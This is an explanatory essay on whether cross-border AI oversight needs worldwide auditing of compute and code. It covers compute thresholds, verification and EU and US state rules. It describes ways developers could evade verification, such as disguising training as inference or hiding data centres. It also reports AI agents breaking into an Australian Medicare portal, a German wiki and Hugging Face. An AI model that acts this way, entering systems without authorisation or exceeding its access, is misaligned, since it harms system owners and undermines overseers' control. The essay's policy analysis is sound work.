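# Does cross-border AI oversight require global auditing of compute and code, and would it centralise power?

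## What cross-border AI oversight is and what it can inspect

Cross-border AI oversight is the effort by governments, alone or together, to find out who is building and using AI models when the work spans several countries, and to check that they follow the rules. This is difficult because a regulator's authority mostly ends at its country's border, while a model can be sent abroad as a file. Some researchers conclude that effective oversight would require worldwide monitoring of the chips that train and run models, as well as inspection of the models themselves. Critics respond that whoever ran such a system would hold dangerous power.

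Very little cross-border AI oversight exists as international law. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but the channel was not yet working two months later, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, oversight relies on national laws, some of which apply far outside the country that passed them.

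### One model, several countries

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which chips process huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can then run the model, which is called inference.

These steps can take place in different countries, as they do for the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relays Financial Times reporting that parts of Qwen's large training runs take place in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Non-Chinese operators own the buildings and rent out the American firm Nvidia's high-end chips, which US rules bar from direct export to China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most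 chips of this class. Alibaba then releases models that developers anywhere may use and modify for free. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) reports that the US share of model downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face fell from 60 percent to 16 percent in four years, and attributes the fall to cheap Chinese alternatives.

Offshore training is a large business. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's computing power for AI by the end of 2026. Ownership can also be complicated. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to use about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud firm whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

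Each government involved can reach some of this. Chinese authorities can reach Alibaba's offices, staff and records in China, but they have no right to enter and inspect a building in Malaysia. Malaysia has authority over the building. Since July 2025 it has required permits for US high-performance chips, to stop traders from moving them onward, and its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Those disclosures would not identify the model that a tenant is training.

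The United States oversees AI abroad through controls on chips, which it expanded considerably on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of compute. The rule covers chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The United States thus claims authority over a contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer because the chips contain American technology. Apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the licence requirement depends on who the customer is and how much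 compute it gets, not on what the resulting model can do.

The countries where people use the model can still control what their own agencies buy and what companies sell on their territory. For example, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems, though Microsoft had already offered a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. In practice, none of these governments can control copies on private machines. A single copy needs relatively little compute, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running one (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

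### Measuring training and inference

Training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of closely connected chips, often running for months. Running one copy of the trained model, which is called inference, might take a few dozen. Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute because so many people run so many copies. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of the division's workload.

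The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip.) To get the total, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, by the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the running time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

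10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Lawmakers have set thresholds based on the total number of operations used to train a model, and the European Union's is 10²⁵. This total is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a general model like GPT-4 needed. A threshold low enough to cover specialised models of that size would also cover a great many harmless ones.

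### Why proposals start with compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable because they need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whose machines would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. They concede that a state could still hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant.

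Compute is also excludable, meaning that a chip's holder can stop other people from using it and its maker can decline to ship it. After the American rule of November 2026, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speeds, so a law can set a numerical limit. The November rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export rules. TechCrunch converts that to about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA repeats.

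The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Chips pass from a designer to a fabrication plant, then to a data centre, whose owner uses them or rents them out. In Sastry and colleagues' figures, from 2024 and earlier, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, TSMC fabricated the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and three American companies dominated cloud rental outside China. The chain is most concentrated at an earlier stage, the making of the machines TSMC depends on to print extremely fine patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a government that loses access to them cannot quickly find another supplier.

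Data, algorithms and weights behave differently. Once someone publishes them, copying costs almost nothing, and taking down the original does not recall the copies. The US government found this out in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip has a finite capacity, and while one person is using it another cannot. Sastry and colleagues score the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, like this:

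| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The "high" for trained models in the bottom row presumably reflects how few organisations can make a leading one. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect bias towards AI developers. They also expect compute's advantage to shrink, because as algorithms and hardware improve, a given ability takes less compute and becomes harder to detect.

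Recent events only partly fit the table. The November 2026 rule tightened control over chips and removed an export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. This looks like a judgement that a state can control chips more easily than weights, though the weights control was part of a larger package that the administration was repealing anyway. But chips can also be moved across borders illegally. The Decoder relays a report that DeepSeek trained on thousands of Nvidia chips smuggled into China from data centres in Southeast Asia.

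### What an inspector could look at

An overseer can know where a data centre is and still know little about what was produced there. Overseers might examine six things, and how easily they can access each one is a poor guide to how much they would learn from it about a model's dangers.

A count of chips gives an upper limit on how much AI training somebody could do in a given time, but it doesn't show whether they did any. Most data centres that run AI also run ordinary computing jobs, and in the cloud the owner of the chips is usually not the one using them.

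Oversight can also cover the workload, the job that the chips are doing. Data-centre operators already know how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much internet traffic. Heim and colleagues note that this can help to separate inference from training, because a cluster serving customers has constant outside traffic, while one in training mostly reads data stored on site. The method may not work on someone trying to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a state that slows its training until the chip activity resembles inference. The run would then need twice the time or twice the chips, which a determined government might accept. Even a correct classification does not show what the model has learned.

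Training records are the developer's own logs of the data, the settings, the amount of computation and the intermediate versions of the model. They give the fullest history of how the model was made, but the developer writes them and can leave things out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several remedies, including repeating part of the logged computation to see whether the results match. The paper describes detecting data and code designed to fool this check as an open problem.

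An inspector who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's outer filters, test it for as long as they like, and confirm that the version on sale is the version that passed. But nobody can yet read the weights of a model as large as DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters by The Wire China's count, and list what it will do. The weights also don't come with the training data, which is why professionals call the Chinese releases open-weight rather than open-source. Giving an inspector access is also risky for the developer, because anyone who copies the weights has the product.

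Code shows how training proceeds, which filters stand between the model and its users, and what the system logs. The abilities that emerged from training are in the weights, so a reviewer who reads only code will miss them. Inspectors also need enough access to know that the code they have read is the code the chips are running, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out.

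Behaviour is what the model does when someone uses it. If a model is on public sale, a regulator can often test its behaviour with an ordinary account. These tests come closest to what most people want to know, such as whether the model would help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. But they cover only the prompts the testers thought of and the copy they tested. People who download the weights can alter the model afterwards, and Sastry and colleagues note that even changes that need little compute can make it less safe.

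### Reporting, monitoring, audit and verification

These four words often stand in for one another, although they require quite different powers.

Reporting means that the government relies on information the regulated party supplies about itself. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters may send advanced chips to American-owned users in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries without a licence if they file a monthly report listing the parties, product, quantity and date.

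Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information by any party. A running log of a data centre's power use would be one example. In March 2025, the US demanded another, the close monitoring of every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips to Malaysia.

In an audit, an outsider checks records, systems or a model at a given time against a stated standard. An auditor who approves a developer's safety tests in June does not know what the developer changes in July.

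Verification has to work between parties who do not trust one another. Baker and colleagues split the task into checking that declarations of large-scale compute use are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how reporting can be extended to include the first check. Operators would declare the workloads on their chips, and a technical body would coordinate the rerunning of declared jobs to check the declarations' accuracy. The body could also restrict the connections between chips, to make permitted inference easier to tell from forbidden training.

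Rerunning a declared job cannot expose an undeclared data centre. To find one, Baker and colleagues look partly to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These sources already exist, unlike many of the technical devices they describe. They also caution that a model could still be dangerous even if a state proved that it stayed under a rule's limit on computing operations.

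### Three senses of centralisation

Baker et al. and Sastry et al. both list centralised power among the risks of such schemes, and the phrase covers several worries. Power could centralise politically in a government or a world body, for instance one that could order data centres to shut down. It could centralise economically in a few large companies. It could also centralise geopolitically in the states that hold the chips, leaving other states to ask for them.

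## The argument from cross-border models to worldwide monitoring

The case for worldwide monitoring has six premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. National rules leak, because developers can move their work abroad and anyone can copy published weights.
3. States therefore need a common rule.
4. Rival states will not keep a common rule if they cannot verify that the others are keeping it.
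5. Verifying that nobody breaks the rule means covering all the compute that could break it.
6. A count of chips does not show what the chips are doing, so inspectors must examine workloads, weights or code as well.

The conclusion is that effective oversight requires global auditing of compute and code.

Each premise is plausible on its own. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "rule", which could mean a duty to report accidents or a ban on building a certain kind of machine. The later premises are far more convincing if it means a ban.

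### Harm across borders: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government released in November. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

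An American company's system broke into an Australian government computer, so the first premise is literally true. Australia's own systems missed the intrusion, and it depended on the company to find out. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, but emailed the Australian authorities only on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

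The damage was small. The portal held only aggregated figures, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Chip monitoring would probably have added little, because an overseer watching OpenAI's data centres would have seen ordinary chip use. A duty to notify foreign governments promptly and a better-defended server would both have helped. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a rule about products on sale in Australia would probably not have covered it.

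A second case supports the same conclusion. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

The argument from cross-border harm to worldwide auditing depends on harms so severe that states could not tolerate even one failure. In an opinion article for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, fears such harm from superintelligence, by which he means autonomous AI vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Someone who thinks this unlikely can accept everything above about Medicare and still see no need for the rest of the argument.

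### How far national rules leak

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, warns that developers can get around checks based on where chips are or where they were shipped by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Alibaba and ByteDance rent capacity in Southeast Asia to use chips they cannot import, not to escape a safety rule at home. Their staff, offices and most of their assets stayed within reach of the Chinese government, which could regulate what they train abroad, so renting abroad gets around rules about buildings and chips much more easily than rules about companies.

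Copying is the more serious way for a model to escape control, because nobody could cut off access to a model whose weights sit on thousands of private machines. A government can act against a model that exists only on its developer's servers. Miotti recounts in Persuasion that the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic then had to disable both.

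The further open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, the less copying weakens a national rule. Suppose a country stops its companies from releasing models that can find serious flaws in banking software, and a foreign open-weight model reaches the same ability eight months later. Banks might be able to repair a good deal of software in those eight months, so a rule that only delays access can still be worth having. If the lag were only a few weeks, the rule would achieve little.

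An average lag can mislead because a model might trail by a year in general ability but by much less in the one ability that worries a regulator. The rule can also change the lag. Slowing the leaders slows everyone if the followers learn mainly by imitating them, but it lets the followers catch up if they make their own discoveries.

The essay *America First* argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, so perhaps the United States could slow AI progress without international coordination. The need to coordinate with China rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States. This seems a fair challenge to anyone who treats coordination as the only option, but it applies only while the American lead lasts, and a slowdown would use up some of that lead.

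### Would rivals need a common rule, and would they keep it?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the usual reason for thinking that nobody can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Take two developers who can either pace their work or race, and give the outcomes some invented values:

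| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced.

Verification would need a penalty behind it to fix this game, because a developer that knows for certain that its rival is pacing still gains by racing. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, racing is worth 4 − *pF*, and pacing becomes the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. With a 50 percent chance of detection the penalty must exceed 2, while with a 90 percent chance it need only exceed about 1.1. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for gaps in coverage, at least against states and companies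 that care about penalties.

Miotti argues that the game is different because no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a superintelligence, since the winner would lose control too. In the table, that would lower the value of racing alone from 4 to perhaps 2. Each country would then do best by matching its rival, whether the rival paces or races. Verification would provide most of what is needed for both to pace, because each side wants to hold back and lacks only the confidence that the other will. The essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* similarly argues for technical tools that would let the two countries pace AI development without naively trusting one another. Inspections cannot settle the political question of whether their leaders see the danger as Miotti does.

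Developers do sometimes slow down alone. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was forced to pause its own training because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. But that pause was a response to an emergency, so it is little evidence of whether a company would hold back for years while its competitors went on.

The common rule might also be an agreement among companies. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three American state AI safety laws asked the leading developers to coordinate a slower pace themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). American companies could make such a deal under American courts and auditors, without foreign inspectors, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

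If states do want a treaty, they face what *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims". A developer can prove that it ran a safety test by letting someone repeat it. To prove that it did no forbidden training, it has to account for all its chips and then persuade a suspicious rival that it has no others.

The evidence that would reassure the rival may also help its armed forces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even the location and capacity of a data centre could reveal strategically sensitive information. A state that will not accept an unverifiable rule may therefore also refuse intrusive verification. In that case the fourth premise leads to no agreement, and so to no worldwide auditing.

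### Covering everyone who could break the rule

Suppose that a treaty forbids some kind of training, and that 20 jurisdictions have data centres capable of it. Give each a 5 percent chance of hosting a violation that nobody detects. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction hosts a violation is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 percent, even though each country looks quite safe taken alone. To bring the total down to 5 percent, each country would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.26 percent, roughly one in 390. This is why people who cannot accept a single violation want every jurisdiction covered, and covered well.

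This result depends heavily on the assumption that violations are independent, however. Suppose instead that they happen only if someone discovers a way to fool the inspectors' equipment, and that the method then spreads everywhere. Each country still has a 5 percent chance of a violation, but the chance of at least one violation is also only 5 percent, because they all happen together or not at all. Any failure would therefore affect all 20 countries.

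If one developer is certain to break the rule and equally likely to do so in any of the 20 countries, each country's chance of a violation is again 5 percent, but the chance of a violation somewhere is 100 percent. A 5 percent chance in each country is therefore compatible with any overall chance from 5 to 100 percent, depending on how the countries' risks are connected.

A determined developer would look for the country with the weakest inspection rather than choose one at random, so tightening the rules in 19 countries might send it to the twentieth. Against such a developer, the weakest jurisdiction matters more than the average one, which favours wide coverage.

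Assuming that all 20 countries are equally risky has the opposite effect. If two countries have a 5 percent chance each and the other 18 have 0.1 percent each, because they have few chips or few capable developers, the total falls to about 11 percent. The first two countries account for most of that risk, so inspecting them properly would reduce it more than adding the other 18 to the treaty.

A treaty must also define which compute is "able to break" the rule, and the answer changes with the limit. Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed. In a year it performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations. The smallest cluster that could exceed a limit within a year is then:

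| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to exceed it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 790 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 80 |

Inspectors enforcing the highest of these limits could ignore any operator with only a few hundred chips and no way to pool them with others, but inspectors enforcing the lowest would have to check many universities and ordinary companies.

Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from governance, partly to protect privacy. That works as long as dangerous training requires a large cluster, but Miotti warns in Persuasion that within a few years it may not. He gives this as a reason to act soon. It is also a problem for the system he wants, because a treaty that began by covering a few hundred data centres might have to keep expanding its coverage to remain effective.

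### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors do need more than a count of chips, as the sixth premise states. But under that premise they could examine workloads, weights or code, while the conclusion would require them to audit code in every case. Which of these they need to examine depends on what the rule forbids.

If states limit the amount of computation in a training run, inspectors need to know how much computation took place and whether it was training. They may have to examine or rerun some code to be sure, but they do not have to judge what the finished model can do. If the rule requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, inspectors need access to the models and can largely ignore the chips. A ban on research towards superintelligence would be the most intrusive to enforce. Researchers can improve an algorithm with modest compute, so inspectors would have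 to look at code, experiments and the work of individual people.

Scientists disagree about how much of this is technically possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks inspectors can verify several things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, how it is divided between training and inference, and whether the developer followed agreed safety tests. The Board does not think they can verify a model's inner workings that soon. Expert estimates for developing hardware-based checks good enough for rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

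Low-technology inspection might avoid some of that uncertainty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies and data centres, where they could examine equipment and question employees. It compares hiding a training run from them to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This is persuasive for places where inspectors are present, but someone would first have to find any secret data centre.

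### How the aim changes the coverage

Putting four possible aims side by side shows how much the conclusion depends on which one states have in mind.

| Aim | Whom the system must cover | What inspectors must see | If one capable country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers whose systems can cause harm abroad | Incident logs and the developer's account of what happened | Its incidents may stay hidden, but reports from elsewhere keep their value |
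| Mutual recognition of tests | Developers who want access to the participating markets | Test methods and results, sometimes the model itself | Other countries test its models themselves |
| Cap on training | Every operator with enough chips to exceed the cap in a useful time | Chip numbers, locations and workloads | Its developers can pull ahead, and members may leave |
| Ban on superintelligence | Every operation that could build one, including secret ones | Chips, workloads, research and code | One success there could defeat the whole purpose |

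A reporting agreement can start with two countries and grow. After the Medicare case, Australia would have gained something from an agreement with the United States alone, because OpenAI is an American company. Such a system still needs some checking, since a company can withhold bad news, but occasional audits of incident logs and protection for whistleblowers would be far more limited than tracking the world's chips.

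Mutual recognition means that one country accepts safety tests done in another. China already requires registration and testing of models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both the United States and China would benefit from sharing advances in testing and safety. A government that doubts a foreign test can repeat it before allowing the model on its market. Repeating the test protects customers in that market, but it doesn't cover developers that never sell abroad or weights that people download privately.

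The argument for worldwide monitoring becomes stronger when an agreement caps training. Members' developers give up larger models, so members will want to know that their rivals are doing the same. But they may only need to learn of a serious violation early enough to respond, rather than be certain that nobody anywhere is cheating. If a forbidden training run takes six months, a system that usually detects it within two may be adequate.

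The argument for worldwide monitoring is strongest for a ban on superintelligence, because the ban's supporters believe that building superintelligence even once could kill everyone. They therefore cannot treat a missed violation as an ordinary enforcement failure to correct later. Later sections discuss whether states could tolerate any gaps in monitoring, and agreements that begin with only a few countries.

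### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the strongest and most general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

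The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present world, and it has three features:

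- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The measures needed to stabilise such a world depend on the danger. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among the millions able to do it, a few would want to, and some of those would not care about being caught. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so states would need surveillance close enough to stop them before they acted.

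If a weapon rewarded whichever state struck first, monitoring citizens more closely would not help much. Bostrom thinks it might even make matters worse, since well-organised states have fought the bloodiest wars. The remedy in this case is global governance that can restrain states. Some dangers would require both monitoring and global governance. For example, if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its population would endanger all the others.

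Less strict oversight is enough when harm builds up slowly from many small acts, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape.

Bostrom mentions AI mainly as an example of bad incentives among powerful actors. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor. On this reading, monitoring would focus on a small number of developers and governments, so the argument supports inspecting large AI projects far more than surveilling the public.

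That would change if dangerous AI needed only ordinary hardware. Bostrom points out that restricting materials works against some threats but fails when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Advanced AI chips are currently more like enriched uranium, scarce and hard to make. If Miotti is right that dangerous AI will require fewer resources, the hardware it needs will become more like glass, and a government that still wanted to prevent every violation would have to start monitoring people.

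Bostrom also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. International agreements can take decades and a reliable surveillance system takes years to build, but a new discovery might give only days of warning. This is a serious point, although it also supports preparing for many dangers that may never arrive.

He calls the argument a "pro tanto reason" for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength, he says, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, such as the possibility that surveillance could help despots, and does not judge whether the measures would be desirable all things considered. He suggests that it may be prudent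 to begin with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, Bostrom's reason for surveillance is much weaker, even without considering the dangers of surveillance.

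### Who is asking for verification

Demand for verification used to come mostly from researchers and campaigners. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They feared that automating AI research with AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the statement, quotes them as writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

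The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause, and the request does not mention inspecting the world's chips. Their concern carries some weight because they know the technology well, but they also work for companies that would find a slowdown much easier to bear if competitors had to slow down too.

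*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a response in which OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so. The Institute for Progress (IFP) then made more specific recommendations. It wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. IFP describes this as creating an option for later cooperation.

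The UN's scientific advisers made a more cautious case in 2025 for verification as a way to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and build confidence between states. Because hardware checks would take years to develop and install, they favoured starting with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. Their brief is an independent assessment and does not commit the UN.

Campaigners go further, to varying degrees. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that safety advocates in the United States will next ask for independent safety audits and checks on where chips are located. It also quotes the group Pause AI, which wants a treaty to pause development and says China would have to sign it.

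Miotti's proposed ban on superintelligence comes closest to requiring global auditing of compute and code, but even he does not assume that every country would join. He proposes that member countries use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to stop non-members from developing it.

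## Compute reporting and its thresholds

Governments already use training compute to decide which AI developers must give them information, without a treaty or a shared inspectorate. The European Union asks developers how many operations they used in training. California uses that number only to decide which companies its law covers, then asks those companies about safety. The US federal government required reports on large training runs until 2025 and now gathers information mainly about who rents American chips abroad.

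### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies reserve chips long before a large run, so the Commission asks them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to estimate the total before training starts. A developer can therefore send the notice before the model exists. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains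 the method. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the computing resources and energy they used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends partly on what compute its developer counts. A developer that generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and uses the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests and experiments that only informed its staff. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

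A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence. The European Commission will not exempt a model for having good safeguards, because the model still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ in the stricter class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

These duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. Offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model above the threshold in Malaysia and released it in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. The Act's exemptions for free and open-source models do not cover the stricter class.

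Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, restrict a model's access to the market and evaluate the model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed other parts of the Act but left these rules on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

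The Commission's authority is limited to the European market, so a developer that keeps its model out of Europe has no obligations to the Commission, however much compute it used.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, certain frontier developers must put safety frameworks in place, and disclose and report safety incidents. Developers send the incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties.

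SB 53 does not require anyone to report a compute total. Each company works out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and the state has no routine way to check a company that stays silent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier law. These laws can cover foreign developers if people in the state use their models, since neither California's nor New York's definition of a frontier developer depends on where the company is headquartered. A state would still struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no staff, customers or assets in the United States.

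The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would turn the Californian and New York approach into federal law and permanently bar the states from enforcing their own versions. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that enforcement would rest with a single official in the Commerce Department, so nobody else could enforce the law if that official chose not to. The bill's full licensing scheme would apply only above very high levels of revenue and spending on AI. A dollar threshold avoids some of the problems of counting operations, but a well-funded newcomer with no revenue could fall below it.

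### Working out the total

A developer can estimate its training compute from the size of the model and of the training data. Developers measure the data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

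training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

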